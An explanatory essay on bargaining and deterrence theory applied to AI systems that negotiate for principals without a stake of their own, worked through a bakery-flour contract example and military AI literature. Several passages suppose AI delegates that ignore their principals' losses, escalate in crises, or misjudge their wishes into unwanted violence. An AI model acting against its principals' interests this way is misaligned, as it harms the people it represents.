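# Bargaining and deterrence when the negotiating agent has no stake of its own

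## What do theories of bargaining and deterrence assume about losses?

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies how two sides divide the gain from an agreement. Deterrence theory, which grew up around nuclear weapons after 1945, studies when the threat of punishment keeps someone from acting. Both explain behaviour by what each side stands to lose. People concede because they would lose something if talks failed, and they hold back because they would lose something if punished. The simplest versions of both theories assume that whoever makes a choice also bears the resulting losses.

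Negotiating through a representative splits those roles. The principal is the person, firm or state for whom the negotiation takes place and who bears its results. The delegate makes the offers, acceptances and threats, and the counterpart is the party on the other side. The law has long had rules for this arrangement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), a law article, opens with a definition under which the principal agrees that the agent's acts can change the principal's legal relations. Human agents usually have a stake in the result too, such as a commission or a job, but an AI system may have none. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) models consumer markets in which AI agents have authority to negotiate and decide for buyers and business owners, and looks for ways those people can lose money.

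Suppose a bakery chain has an AI system negotiate a new contract with a flour mill. The contract would be worth 100 (in thousands of dollars) to the two firms together, and the price determines how they split it. If the talks fail, the bakery loses 20 because its ovens stand idle while it looks for another mill. The mill has other buyers and loses nothing. Midway through the talks, the mill's sales director writes to the AI system that the mill will withhold Friday's delivery unless the bakery pays a surcharge of 8 on flour it has already ordered. Losing the delivery would also idle the ovens and cost the bakery 20. The AI system would bear none of that loss, and the mill has no way to harm it.

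### Three meanings of "no stake"

A stake, strictly, is a gain or loss that falls on the decider itself and depends on the outcome. Saying that a system has "no stake" can mean at least three things, which have different consequences, so a threat against such a system does not necessarily fail.

A delegate may have no payoff of its own. A lawyer on a flat fee comes close to this, since the fee is the same whether the client wins or loses. Or a delegate may be safe from punishment because the counterpart has no means of hurting it. Either condition can easily hold without the other. A salesperson on commission loses money when a deal fails, even if the counterpart has no way to hurt them. An envoy on a fixed salary gains nothing from the treaty, but the other side may be able to imprison them.

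The remaining meaning concerns how the delegate chooses. A loss-insensitive delegate gives some or all of the principal's losses no weight, while a faithful delegate weighs the principal's gains and losses exactly as the principal would. A delegate that has no payoff of its own or is safe from punishment could be either. The flat-fee lawyer can be faithful, and many people with money in a deal are careless about their partners' losses.

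For software, the distinction is fairly concrete. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who define a rational agent as one that picks the action it expects to maximise its "performance measure". That definition doesn't require the agent to gain or suffer anything. Its choices depend on what the measure includes. The bakery's system will give up other things to avoid idle ovens if the engineers subtract 20 from its score for them, but the 20 won't affect its choices if they score it only on the price in the signed contract.

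### Losses at the bargaining table

Bargaining theory usually starts from a rule that Nash (1950) derived in *The Bargaining Problem* from a few conditions on a reasonable agreement. Two bargainers should not settle on one outcome when another would suit them both better. Bargainers in identical positions should do equally well. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway should not change the agreement. Nash measured outcomes in utility, a number for how strongly someone prefers an outcome, with an arbitrary unit. He proved that the only rule meeting these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal.

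Let the bakery be side 1 and receive x, so that the mill, side 2, receives 100 − x. Write d1 and d2 for what each gets if the talks fail. If utility is linear in money, meaning that each extra thousand is worth as much as the last, the bargainers maximise

(x − d1)(100 − x − d2).

The two brackets always add up to 100 − d1 − d2, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

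x = (100 + d1 − d2)/2.

If neither side would lose anything without a deal, both disagreement values are 0 and each side gets 50. In the bakery's case d1 is −20, so the bakery gets 40 and the mill 60. Each is 60 better off than without a deal, which matches Nash's result that two sides bargaining over money make the same profit. The ovens never stop, but the bakery still gets 10 less because they would have stopped without a deal. In general, a possible breakdown loss lowers a side's share by half the loss and raises the other side's share by the same amount. Only the difference between the two losses matters, so if the mill would also lose 20, each side gets 50 again.

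The economist Rasmusen derives an even split from a different model, in which a tougher stance wins a larger share but raises the risk that talks break down. The bargainer with the larger share loses more if they do, and so has less reason to be tough. This result also depends on bargainers wanting to avoid a loss.

In Nash's formula, d1 represents the first bargainer's own loss, because each bargainer maximises "the utility to himself of the ultimate bargain". When a delegate does the bargaining, somebody has to decide which number to use for d1. Using the bakery's −20 gives it 40. Using zero, because the delegate itself loses nothing, raises the bakery's demand to 50, even though its ovens would still stand idle if the mill refused. If the delegate's own payoff is used throughout and is zero for every possible split, the product is always zero and the formula cannot select a split. Nash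 considered only situations in which both bargainers could gain. He also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. That was already an idealisation for two people bargaining face to face, and it is a stronger one when the counterpart cannot tell whose preferences determine the offers.

Nash's rule does not account for delay. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two sides take turns proposing a division, which the other side accepts or refuses. Each refusal ends the round, and the roles swap. In the best-known version, each side has a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of a gain's value that remains if it arrives one round late. If δ is 0.9, each round of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining value.

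The solution takes two steps. Suppose side 1 keeps a share x of the pie whenever it proposes, and side 2 keeps y whenever it proposes. Side 2 could refuse today and get y next round, which is worth δ2·y to it now, so side 1 need offer no more than that and 1 − x = δ2·y. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − y = δ1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first mover's share:

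x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the side that opens gets about 53 per cent, a small advantage for going first. If the bakery opens and is less patient, with δ1 at 0.8, its share drops to about 36 per cent. If the mill's discount factor is 0.8 instead, the bakery gets about 71 per cent. Impatience reduces a side's share because its only leverage in this game is to refuse an offer, and refusing means waiting. The more a side loses by waiting, the less the other side can offer and still expect it to accept.

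Rubinstein also treats the case where each round costs a side a fixed sum. If the first mover's cost per round is smaller, even slightly, the first mover takes the whole pie. The predicted split therefore depends heavily on whose cost of delay goes into the formula. The bakery must pay wages and rent on idle shops during a delay, while another week of messages costs a program on a server next to nothing. With δ1 equal to 1, the program gets everything under the formula against any opponent who is at all impatient. This doesn't predict what the bakery would get, because its bills mount up in the meantime and the mill may not believe that the program will wait. Whether a principal can profit by sending a delegate who is indifferent to delay depends largely on whether the other side believes the delegate will wait.

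### Commitment

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) showed that a loss can strengthen the side that faces it, whereas in the theories discussed so far it only weakens that side. He studied commitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options to change what the other side does.

His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "not a cent more" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would go higher if he had to. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse to pay it. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house. The tactic can fail if the seller has meanwhile committed himself to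 $19,000, in which case there is no sale, or if he finds the third party and pays a modest sum to have the bet cancelled.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) formalizes the idea. Both sides announce demands. If the demands exceed what is available, each side either stands firm or backs down, and backing down carries a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. Suppose both sides demand 60 out of 100. A side that backs down gives up 20 and receives 40. If the penalty is half a unit per unit conceded, it loses 10 and keeps 30. If the penalty is 2 per unit, it loses all 40, so it might as well stand firm. Dutta reports that in a one-round version of the model, a side benefits from having higher penalties for conceding.

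What triggers a loss therefore matters as much as its size. A bargainer is more willing to concede if breakdown would bring the loss, and less willing if conceding would. Models with alternating offers tend to lead back to Nash's solution, but as the penalties grow very large, the commitment model leads to a different one, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion that depends on the two sides' patience and the ratio of their concession costs. In all these cases the bargainer bears its own penalty, whether that is a forfeited bet or a damaged reputation. Schelling did, however, list handing the whole negotiation to an agent with different incentives as one way to become committed.

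### Threats

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, and compellence uses a threat to bring one about. Schelling proposed the term "compellence," for want of a better one, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He wrote that a side trying to deter lays a minefield and waits, leaving the timing to the other side, whereas a side trying to compel usually has to start something and set a deadline. The mill's message about Friday's delivery is compellent, while a warning from the bakery's delegate not to sell the bakery's reserved flour to a rival would be deterrent.

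The target of a deterrent threat compares two quantities. Let G be its gain from the forbidden act, L the loss that punishment would bring, and p the probability of punishment as the target sees it. The target holds back if

p × L > G.

Suppose the mill could make 6 by selling the reserved flour, and a lawsuit would cost it 30. It will not sell the flour if it thinks the chance of a lawsuit is above one in five.

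With compellence, the cost of complying takes the place of G. The bakery can pay 8 or risk losing 20, so paying makes sense if the chance that the mill will carry out its threat is above 40 per cent. Schelling stressed that a threat works only together with an assurance that compliance will avert the punishment. If there is a probability q that the mill will withhold the flour even after the bakery pays, paying only reduces the risk from p to q, and the bakery should compare (p − q) × L with the cost of complying. With q at 20 per cent, it should pay only if p is above 60 per cent.

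The other condition concerns the threatener, and it largely determines p. A threat is credible if the target has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. *Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, favours a game-theoretic treatment, in which carrying out the threat must be no worse for the threatener, when the time comes, than backing down. Suppose a lawsuit would cost the bakery 10 in fees and recover 7, leaving it 3 worse off than if it did nothing. A mill that knows this will expect no lawsuit, so p falls to zero and the 30 it would have lost no longer deters it. The threat becomes credible if a reputation for suing is worth at least 3 to the bakery in its dealings with other suppliers. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, described threats in general as inherently implausible, since carrying out most of them would hurt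 the threatener.

These two conditions describe the simplest exchange, in which one side acts and the other punishes or does not. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare analyses a longer exchange and finds that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. It is not sufficient because a challenger who would rather fight than live with the status quo will go ahead whatever the defender does. In that case the first condition fails because L is too small. Credibility is not necessary because the challenger may be unwilling to fight too. Suppose the challenger makes a demand, the defender resists or gives in, and the challenger then presses on or backs down. If both sides consider open conflict the worst outcome, neither side's threat to fight is credible. The challenger will have to back down if the defender resists, and if it sees this in advance it makes no demand. The only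 condition Zagare finds necessary for deterrence is that the target would be worse off if the threat were carried out than if it had left things alone.

In the standard account, the target bears the loss L, the threatener bears the cost of punishing, and each makes its own decisions. Schelling noticed that the person deciding may not be the one who bears the loss. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, he recalls the German air raids on London in 1940. For Londoners the bombs were pure suffering. For Churchill and the government they were a cause of inefficiency, because they spoiled transport and made people late for work, and fear of a few casualties was not going to change Churchill's decisions. The bakery's delegate is in a similar position towards the ovens. The loss of 20 affects its comparison only if its choices give weight to the bakery's losses. When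 the delegate is the one making threats, if its measure leaves out the 10 in legal fees, it will sue where its principal would have let the matter drop, which is one reason to take automated threats seriously.

None of the formulas contains a term for fear, though the text around them often mentions it. Schelling quotes a dictionary that defines "deter" as to prevent action "by fear of consequences", and he says that suffering requires a victim who can feel pain "or has something to lose". *Deterrence theory* is more precise. The theory needs only instrumental rationality, which means choosing the option that leads to the outcome one prefers, by whatever procedure and in whatever state of mind. Emotions may shape the preferences, but the prediction depends only on the preferences.

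Schelling also remarked that a driver who bluffs his way through a crossing relies on the other driver caring about his own car or limbs, and that such a threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". This is clearly true of a driverless truck with its accelerator held down, but an unmanned car will brake if its program assigns a large penalty to collisions.

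## Does a delegate need to fear losses for the theory to hold?

What we can call the equivalence argument extends the point about unmanned cars to delegates. Theories of bargaining and deterrence predict behaviour from how choices respond to possible losses. A faithful delegate responds to the principal's possible losses as the principal would. So a threat or an offer should work on the delegate exactly as it would on the principal, even if the delegate feels nothing and has nothing to lose.

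The claim that only choices matter is fairly safe. People often choose differently from what the formulas predict, for example by gambling more when they are losing, but that is a problem for the theory with or without a delegate.

The claim about faithful delegates is true by definition, so the only uncertainty is whether a particular system is faithful. The definition is demanding. Suppose there is an even chance that the mill will carry out its threat to stop the ovens, for an expected loss of 10. An owner who hates the thought of idle ovens might pay 15 to remove the risk. A delegate that refuses to pay more than 10 is then strictly unfaithful, although the owner might later be glad it refused. A faithful delegate must choose as the owner would, including when fear affects the owner's choice, but it doesn't have to feel that fear itself.

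The conclusion also requires that the threat reach the delegate and that the delegate have the information and authority the owner would have. The mill must believe that the delegate is faithful, since it may not make the same threats or offers to a program it thinks is indifferent. A faithful program may still fit the theory better than a human representative does. The mill could bribe or frighten the bakery's purchasing manager, whose choices would then reflect the manager's own gains and losses, but it could not do this to a program without tampering with it.

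### A delegate with two weights

Many delegates will be only partly faithful, and two numbers can describe how. Let g be the principal's gain from a forbidden act and L its loss if the other side punishes the act, which the delegate expects with probability p. The delegate multiplies the gain by a weight μ and the loss by a weight λ. The threat deters it if

pλL > μg.

When the weights μ and λ are equal, they cancel, which leaves the principal's own condition, pL > g. Only the ratio λ/μ affects the delegate's behavior, so a delegate that cares very little about everything, with both weights at a thousandth, behaves just like one with both weights at 1.

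Suppose the bakery could gain 6 by buying some flour from a rival mill, and its current mill warns that it would respond by withholding a delivery, which would cost the bakery 20. The owner would hold back if the chance of punishment were above 30 per cent. A delegate that gives losses half the weight of gains would hold back only above 60 per cent. If λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, falls to 0.3, even certain punishment does not deter the delegate. With λ at 0, no threat deters it, however large, though the mill can still hurt the bakery.

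The same weights also affect whether the delegate's own threats are credible. In the dispute over the reserved flour, the owner would not spend 10 on a lawsuit to recover 7. The delegate sues if μ × 7 > λ × 10, that is, when λ/μ is below 0.7. With λ at 0, the delegate gives no weight to the bakery's losses, so its threat to sue is credible and threats against it fail.

| Weight on losses relative to gains (λ/μ) | The mill's warning deters the delegate if p is above | Does the delegate carry out its own threat to sue? |
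|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | No |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | No |
| 0.5 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.25 | Never, for a loss of 20 | Yes |
| 0 | Never, for any loss | Yes |

As the ratio falls, the delegate becomes harder to deter and more willing to punish, but these changes need not happen at the same ratio. In this example, a threat that is likely enough to be carried out still deters a delegate with a ratio between 0.3 and 0.7, and that delegate's own threat to sue is already credible.

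A low λ removes the reason against punishing, but the delegate also needs some reason to punish. If the mill were bankrupt and a lawsuit would recover nothing, a delegate with λ at 0 would see neither a cost nor a gain in suing. Its decision would then depend on something else, such as a standing instruction to sue over every breach.

The bakery also faces two different losses. The mill would cause the idle ovens, while the bakery would incur the legal fees by suing. A single λ covers both if the delegate's score leaves out losses. But engineers could write a score that counts the ovens and ignores the fees, and that delegate would respond to threats as the owner does while making credible threats of its own. The mill could still stop the lawsuit by threatening to withhold flour, as long as the delegate thought the mill was likely enough to follow through. If the delegate ignored both losses,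 the mill's counter-threat would fail, and the lawsuit would go ahead while the ovens stood idle.

A delegate that gives little weight to losses won't necessarily resist a threat that demands a payment, because paying is a loss too. Its response depends on which losses it ignores. For example, the mill originally demanded a surcharge of 8 and threatened a loss of 20. If the delegate discounts both equally, the discounts cancel, and it pays when p is above 40 per cent, as the owner would. If its score counts money paid out but not idle ovens, it never pays. If its score counts idle ovens but not the surcharge, it pays any surcharge to avoid even the slightest risk.

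### Leaders who escape the costs

Economists have already modelled heads of state who escape the losses from their decisions. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) describes two countries that can fight or pay each other to keep the peace. A war destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, whoever wins, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. The leader who decides holds a share of the country's wealth and would receive a share of the spoils. Political bias, B, is the leader's share of the spoils divided by the leader's share of the wealth. A general who owns 1 per cent of the country's wealth and would keep 3 per cent of any spoils has a bias of 3. In the notation for delegates, B is μ/λ.

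Let w be the country's own wealth, v the rival's wealth and π the chance of winning. The leader wants war if

B × πGv > [C + (1 − π)G] × w.

The left side is the expected spoils multiplied by the bias. The right side is the expected loss, made up of the certain destruction and the chance of handing over wealth to the victor. The bias need not be financial. Jackson and Morelli mention personal recognition, easier re-election in wartime and benefits to friendly companies. The bias can also be below 1, for instance if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

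In one of their examples, both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. A war destroys 10 on each side, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. The expected spoils are 20 and the expected loss is 30, so a leader attacks only if the leader's bias, B, is above 1.5. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10, the difference between those two amounts, to avoid a war. A leader with a bias of 3 values war at 3 × 20 − 30 = 30 but also counts a payment three times over, so 10 is just enough to prevent an attack. If the other leader is unbiased, that leader pays the 10 and there is no war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both prefer to fight, and no payment prevents it.

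In Jackson and Morelli's model, two unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other and the recipient can commit to peace. War destroys some wealth and only transfers the rest, so some payment always leaves both sides better off than fighting. If the recipient can't commit, two unbiased leaders still keep the peace when each side's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, but not in general. For example, a poor country with an even chance against a rich one has little to lose, and may take the money and attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli offer the peace between unbiased leaders as a possible explanation of why democracies rarely fight one another, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. They leave measuring the bias of actual leaders to later work.

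Citizens can gain from a biased leader because the bias brings in the payment of 10. If payments are impossible, they do best with an unbiased one. The stable outcome in the example is one biased and one unbiased leader. But the gain depends on judging the bias correctly. If the winner would take 60 instead of 40, a leader with a bias of 3 would hold out for about 17, the other side would still pay no more than 10, and there would be a war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, and finds that a country able to choose its leader always chooses one biased towards war.

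An AI delegate can be more extreme than these leaders, who own part of the country and so lose something in any war. With λ at 0, B is infinite and the delegate counts gains but not losses, so in the example it would value war at its expected spoils of 20. Threats would not stop it, but a payment of slightly more than 20 would, and an unbiased rival would pay that much if it expected to lose even more by fighting.

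### The case that fear matters

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, thinks that arithmetic of this kind overlooks the importance of the decision-maker's psychology. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nuclear weapons left the psychology of strategy intact because humans still made the decisions, whereas AI replaces the human decision-maker with something that has no body and no evolved emotions. He recalls that leaders in the Cuban missile crisis proceeded tentatively, confused and afraid, and he doubts that their emotions were simply a weakness. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises his earlier book on the subject in similar terms and adds that emotion shapes human judgement "for better and for worse".

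James Johnson concludes in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) that existing theories of deterrence do not apply to AI. He writes that stability in a crisis depends on "reciprocal fear", and that a theory built around human perception and intuition would be redundant if machines faced machines.

Fear in Johnson's sense is mostly each side's expectation that the other may strike first and that waiting would be harmful. A program that estimates the probability of an attack and the harm from waiting is under the same pressure to strike. Johnson describes deterrence as influencing an adversary's sense of risk and its assessment of costs and benefits, and neither requires emotion.

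In his 2018 article, Payne argues that people value what they already hold more than what they might win, which favours defenders. AI has no such attachment, he argues, so attack becomes relatively easier. But this attachment is just a λ larger than μ, which engineers can give a program. If the principal is loss-averse and the delegate is not, the delegate is unfaithful, and deterrence theory predicts what will follow. Models may also pick up such attitudes without anyone intending it. In a later essay, *Will machines make strategy?*, Payne writes that language models do not feel but have absorbed some human psychology from language.

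His point about how people discover their own aims is harder to answer. Wounded prestige can make a state fight over something it had thought minor, and people often don't know how badly they want a thing until the fighting starts. In these cases emotion supplies part of the valuation, so nobody could have written down the right L beforehand. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, draw a related idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that fear warns people of dangers and so shows them what they need to protect. The equivalence argument still holds, because it concerns only delegates that are already faithful, but building a faithful delegate looks considerably harder. Payne ends up close to this position, since he sees the main danger in the gap between how an AI solves a problem and how its human principals would have solved it with the same speed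 and brainpower.

Designers may be able to build some of fear's effects into a delegate. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that "affective steering" shifts the threshold a vision-language model uses to assess hazards. But greater caution about known hazards would not help a delegate recognize a loss that nobody had thought of.

Many of Payne's and Johnson's other reasons would apply equally to a terrified human. Both worry about speed, because automated systems shorten the time for decisions and a state that fears losing its missiles may plan to launch them on the first warning. A frightened officer with the same few minutes would have the same difficulty, and the remedy is more time. Johnson cites a RAND Corporation war game that tentatively found less risk of escalation when humans made most of the decisions. One explanation was that human involvement left more time to back down.

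Opacity is a different problem. Johnson notes that a state that cannot verify a rival's AI may overestimate it, which strengthens deterrence, or underestimate it, which weakens deterrence. In the two-weight condition, this uncertainty is about p and the other side's beliefs about μ and λ. Human leaders are also hard to read, but their rivals know roughly how people behave.

A program can also act on the wrong value of p. If it pursues tactical advantage, it might mistake an attempt to calm a crisis for preparation for an attack, or an enemy might feed it false data. Johnson lists misperception among the reasons deterrence fails between rational humans, so the theory already allows for such errors. Machines may well misread signals more often than people do, as the RAND game suggested, but a preliminary result from a war game is weak evidence of how often.

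Some of Johnson's concerns apply no matter who decides. AI might help a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, and so expect less retaliation. A state also loses less when a drone has no crew, so it may risk drones in small probing attacks. In both cases L is smaller, which means less deterrence under the ordinary condition. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that AI will speed up and distort deterrence without ending it, partly because AI can also help conceal weapons with decoys and false signals. Johnson gives good reasons to expect deterrence to fail more often, but the theory can still apply when it does.

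### How a delegate becomes unfaithful

The simplest way for a delegate to fail its principal is for the instructions to leave out a loss. Suppose the bakery's system is scored on the price of flour and the cost of idle ovens, but not on the time of delivery. The mill offers a discount of 2 if it can deliver at nine in the morning instead of three. The system accepts, the shops have no bread until noon, and the bakery loses 5 in sales. The mill has made no threat and may not know that it has exploited a gap in the instructions. Payne's 2018 article gives a military version, in which people set rules for the use of force and discover in action that the rules don't match what they want. An AI that escalates to meet a fixed standard of credibility may leave them no time to change course.

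A delegate can also count every loss but have the wrong attitude to risk. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five language models a choice between a safe option, a moderate risk and a large risk, all with the same expected value. He described the options as ways either to gain something or to limit a loss. In a story about a championship game, the models took the largest risk in 86 per cent of decisions when their team was behind and in 1 per cent when the score was level. In a maritime crisis, they chose to match the rival's moves rather than negotiate in 75 per cent of decisions when facing a loss and in 45 per cent when facing a gain. In a story about changing careers, however, they were more cautious when facing a loss than when facing a gain. When Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models only the mathematics, the effect disappeared.

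These results conflict with his 2018 view that AI would not share the human tendency to gamble when losing. They are also a problem for anyone relying on a delegate to be faithful, because the models' attitude to risk came from the wording of the problem rather than from a principal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found almost the opposite tendency in a decision model called Jev. When the problem described losses, Jev chose the certain outcome over a gamble of equal expected value in 485 of 500 responses.

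A delegate's attitude to risk could decide whether it pays the mill's surcharge. If the chance of losing 20 is 40 per cent, paying 8 and refusing to pay have the same expected cost. A delegate that prefers certainty will pay, while one that would rather gamble than accept a sure loss will refuse. The owner could have either preference, and a delegate that hasn't been told which will choose correctly only by luck.

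Mistakes about delay have a similar effect. Suppose each week of waiting removes a fifth of a deal's value to the bakery. An offer of 30 today is then better than 40 in two weeks, which is worth 25.6 now. A delegate that ignores this loss will hold out for the 40. There is little direct evidence on how AI models value time. The closest is Payne's 2026 tournament of simulated nuclear crises, where one model was passive in open-ended games and aggressive in those with a deadline. However, the scenarios also differed in other ways.

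Principals might try to avoid these gaps by having the system infer what they want. Payne asks in a 2018 article whether an AI should then act on what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it expects them to want in future. The bakery's owner, for example, might tell the system in September to keep the ovens running at almost any price. When the mill demands its surcharge, she might be so angry that she would rather lose 20 than give in, and a month later wish she had paid. Paying the 8 would follow her instructions and match her later judgement, but it would go against what she wanted when the demand arrived. Payne warns that if a system controlling weapons misjudged its principals' wishes, it could cause catastrophic violence that they never wanted.

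## When does a principal gain by sending a delegate who cares less?

A principal sometimes does better with an unfaithful delegate. Economists call this strategic delegation when the principal chooses such a delegate deliberately. Under Nash's formula, the bakery's owner gets 40 of the 100 if she bargains for herself, while a delegate that treats idle ovens as no loss gets her 50. The mill signs and the ovens keep running, so the owner is 10 better off. The contract is still worth 100, so her gain comes out of the mill's share.

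This works only if the mill knows what the delegate ignores and doesn't expect the owner to step in and correct the delegate. Suppose for now that both conditions hold.

### Schelling's bargaining agents

In his essay on bargaining, Schelling described two ways an agent can strengthen a principal's bargaining position. In one, the principal gives the agent instructions that the other side can see and that are hard to change. For example, a house buyer might be an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000. If the seller knows the directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent can hold to that price without having to bet a third party that he won't pay more. A principal can get the same effect by sending a messenger so far away that new orders could not arrive in time.

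A principal can also make a threat more credible by handing the negotiation to someone with different incentives. A motorist's threat to sue after an accident may not be convincing, because a trial is a lot of trouble for one person. The motorist's insurance company cares more about carrying out the threat, because it has future accidents to settle and needs a reputation for suing, so the other side takes it more seriously. Schelling also suggested using an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs.

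In a footnote, Schelling applied the idea to two cars meeting at a crossing. The first driver to become fully and visibly insured against everything has no reason to avoid an accident, so the other has to yield. The other driver can't respond by buying the same policy, because no company would now sell it to him. Schelling's more serious example was unions that pool their strike funds. Each union then has visibly less reason to avoid a strike, because the others share the cost.

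An agent can also help by lacking the authority to discuss something. Suppose two governments are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to win a concession by threatening to raise an unrelated tariff. If the other government's representatives aren't authorized to discuss other goods, the first government can't use that threat in these talks.

But a delegate who cares less can be a bad bargainer. Schelling mentioned agents whose rewards depend more on whether there is an agreement than on how good it is. If the bakery pays a broker a flat fee for any signed contract, the broker has little reason to resist a high price. The owner gains from a delegate that cares less about what would make her give in, such as idle ovens, but still cares about her share.

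### What visible contracts can achieve

Schelling argued mostly from examples. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves a general result about games in which each player signs a contract with a delegate, who then plays on the player's behalf. If the contracts are common knowledge (everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does), every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, nobody could gain by departing from their plan at any stage, including stages that the players never reach.

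Fershtman and colleagues demonstrate the result with two firms that each choose how much to produce. As an illustration, suppose two mills sell flour at a price of 40 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A mill's profit is then

(30 − total output) × own output.

If the owners choose for themselves, each mill produces 10 and earns 100. If each produced only 7.5, each would earn 112.5, but either could then raise its profit to about 127 by expanding to 11.25. Contracts can remove that temptation. Suppose each manager's pay makes it best to produce 7.5 and to match any increase by the other mill. If one mill expands to 8, the other will too, and each mill's profit will fall to 112. These simple contracts allow some other equilibria, but the theorem shows that suitable contracts can leave only one. The outcome is Pareto-optimal for the two mills, but the bakeries pay more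 for their flour.

The theorem shows that suitable contracts exist, but not that principals will choose them. A 90-10 split and an even split are both Pareto-optimal, and different contracts can support each. Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* extends the result to every outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure for itself, including wasteful ones. With so many possible equilibria, the theory does little to predict which will occur unless something limits the contracts. Polo and Tedeschi acknowledge that real contracts rarely depend on both delegates' actions, but they think contracts that do can represent more realistic arrangements.

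### Risk

Suppose a principal and a counterpart bargain over 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The principal's utility is the square root of the money she receives, so 100 is worth only twice as much to her as 25. She therefore dislikes gambles, and would accept a certain 25 in place of a coin toss for 100. The counterpart is risk-neutral, which means that only the average amount matters to him. If x is her share, Nash's rule maximises

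√x × (100 − x).

The maximum is where 100 − x = 2x, so she gets 33.3. If she sends a risk-neutral delegate, the rule maximises x × (100 − x) instead, and she gets 50. Her own utility rises from 5.8 to 7.1.

The split depends on how much risk of losing the deal each side would accept to get one more unit. At an even split, a risk-neutral bargainer would accept a risk of about 2 per cent to move from 50 to 51, while the principal would accept only about 1 per cent, so she has more reason to give way. When her share is 33.3, both would accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent.

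A delegate who enjoys risk would take more of it than is good for the principal. Suppose the delegate's utility is the square of the money, and the two sides can agree to a lottery. Nash's rule then selects a coin toss for the whole 100. The toss gives the principal an expected utility of 5, which is less than she would get by bargaining for herself.

### Delay

With both discount factors at 0.9, the side that opens Rubinstein's game gets 0.526 of the pie. If it sends a delegate with a discount factor of 0.99, its share becomes

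(1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.917.

The counterpart accepts the remaining 0.083 because refusing would bring only 0.092 a round later, which is worth 0.083 now. The delegate and the counterpart agree immediately, so the principal loses nothing to delay even though the delegate is patient.

If the counterpart also sends a delegate with a discount factor of 0.99, the two sides still agree at once, and the opening side gets 0.503, close to an even split. But if neither delegate minds delay at all, both discount factors are 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and neither delegate has a reason to hurry. Their principals still lose a tenth of the remaining value in every round, so after seven rounds less than half is left. This could easily happen if both delegates are programs and nobody has built in a penalty for delay. Even a small penalty for each delegate would restore the pressure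 to settle.

### A final offer

In an ultimatum game, one side proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) analyses a version with 12 euros, in which a refusal leaves the proposer with 2 and the responder with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder accepts any offer and the proposer keeps everything. But if the responder first commits, visibly and irrevocably, to refusing less than 10, the proposer does best to offer 10 and keep 2. In the paper's experiment, responders asked for much less than 10.

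A delegate can supply the commitment. Suppose the responder hires someone who earns a fee only if the responder's share is at least 10, and who would lose a little reputation by accepting less. The responder herself would take 3 rather than nothing, but the delegate would refuse it, so the proposer has to offer 10. If the threshold were 11, the proposer would prefer no deal, which yields 2, to a deal that leaves only 1. The responder therefore needs to know how much the proposer would have without a deal.

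*Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) gives a similar example from politics, in which a delegate known for environmental views would suffer career damage from signing a deal for a destructive construction project. The delegate will accept only an offer that makes up for this harm, so the side that sent the delegate can get better terms.

Human delegates also need a reason to work. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, Cai and Cont (2004) study a seller who pays an agent commission only on the part of the price above a minimum. The minimum makes the agent a tougher bargainer, but the contract also has to motivate the agent and suit agents of different quality. In their model, the seller does best by giving weaker agents less discretion and weaker incentives than stronger agents.

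### When both sides choose their delegates

Suppose the owners of the two mills each pay a manager according to revenue minus some fraction of costs. If one manager counts only a quarter of the costs, that mill produces 15. The other mill, whose manager still counts all costs, cuts its output to 7.5. The first mill earns 112.5 and the second earns about 56.

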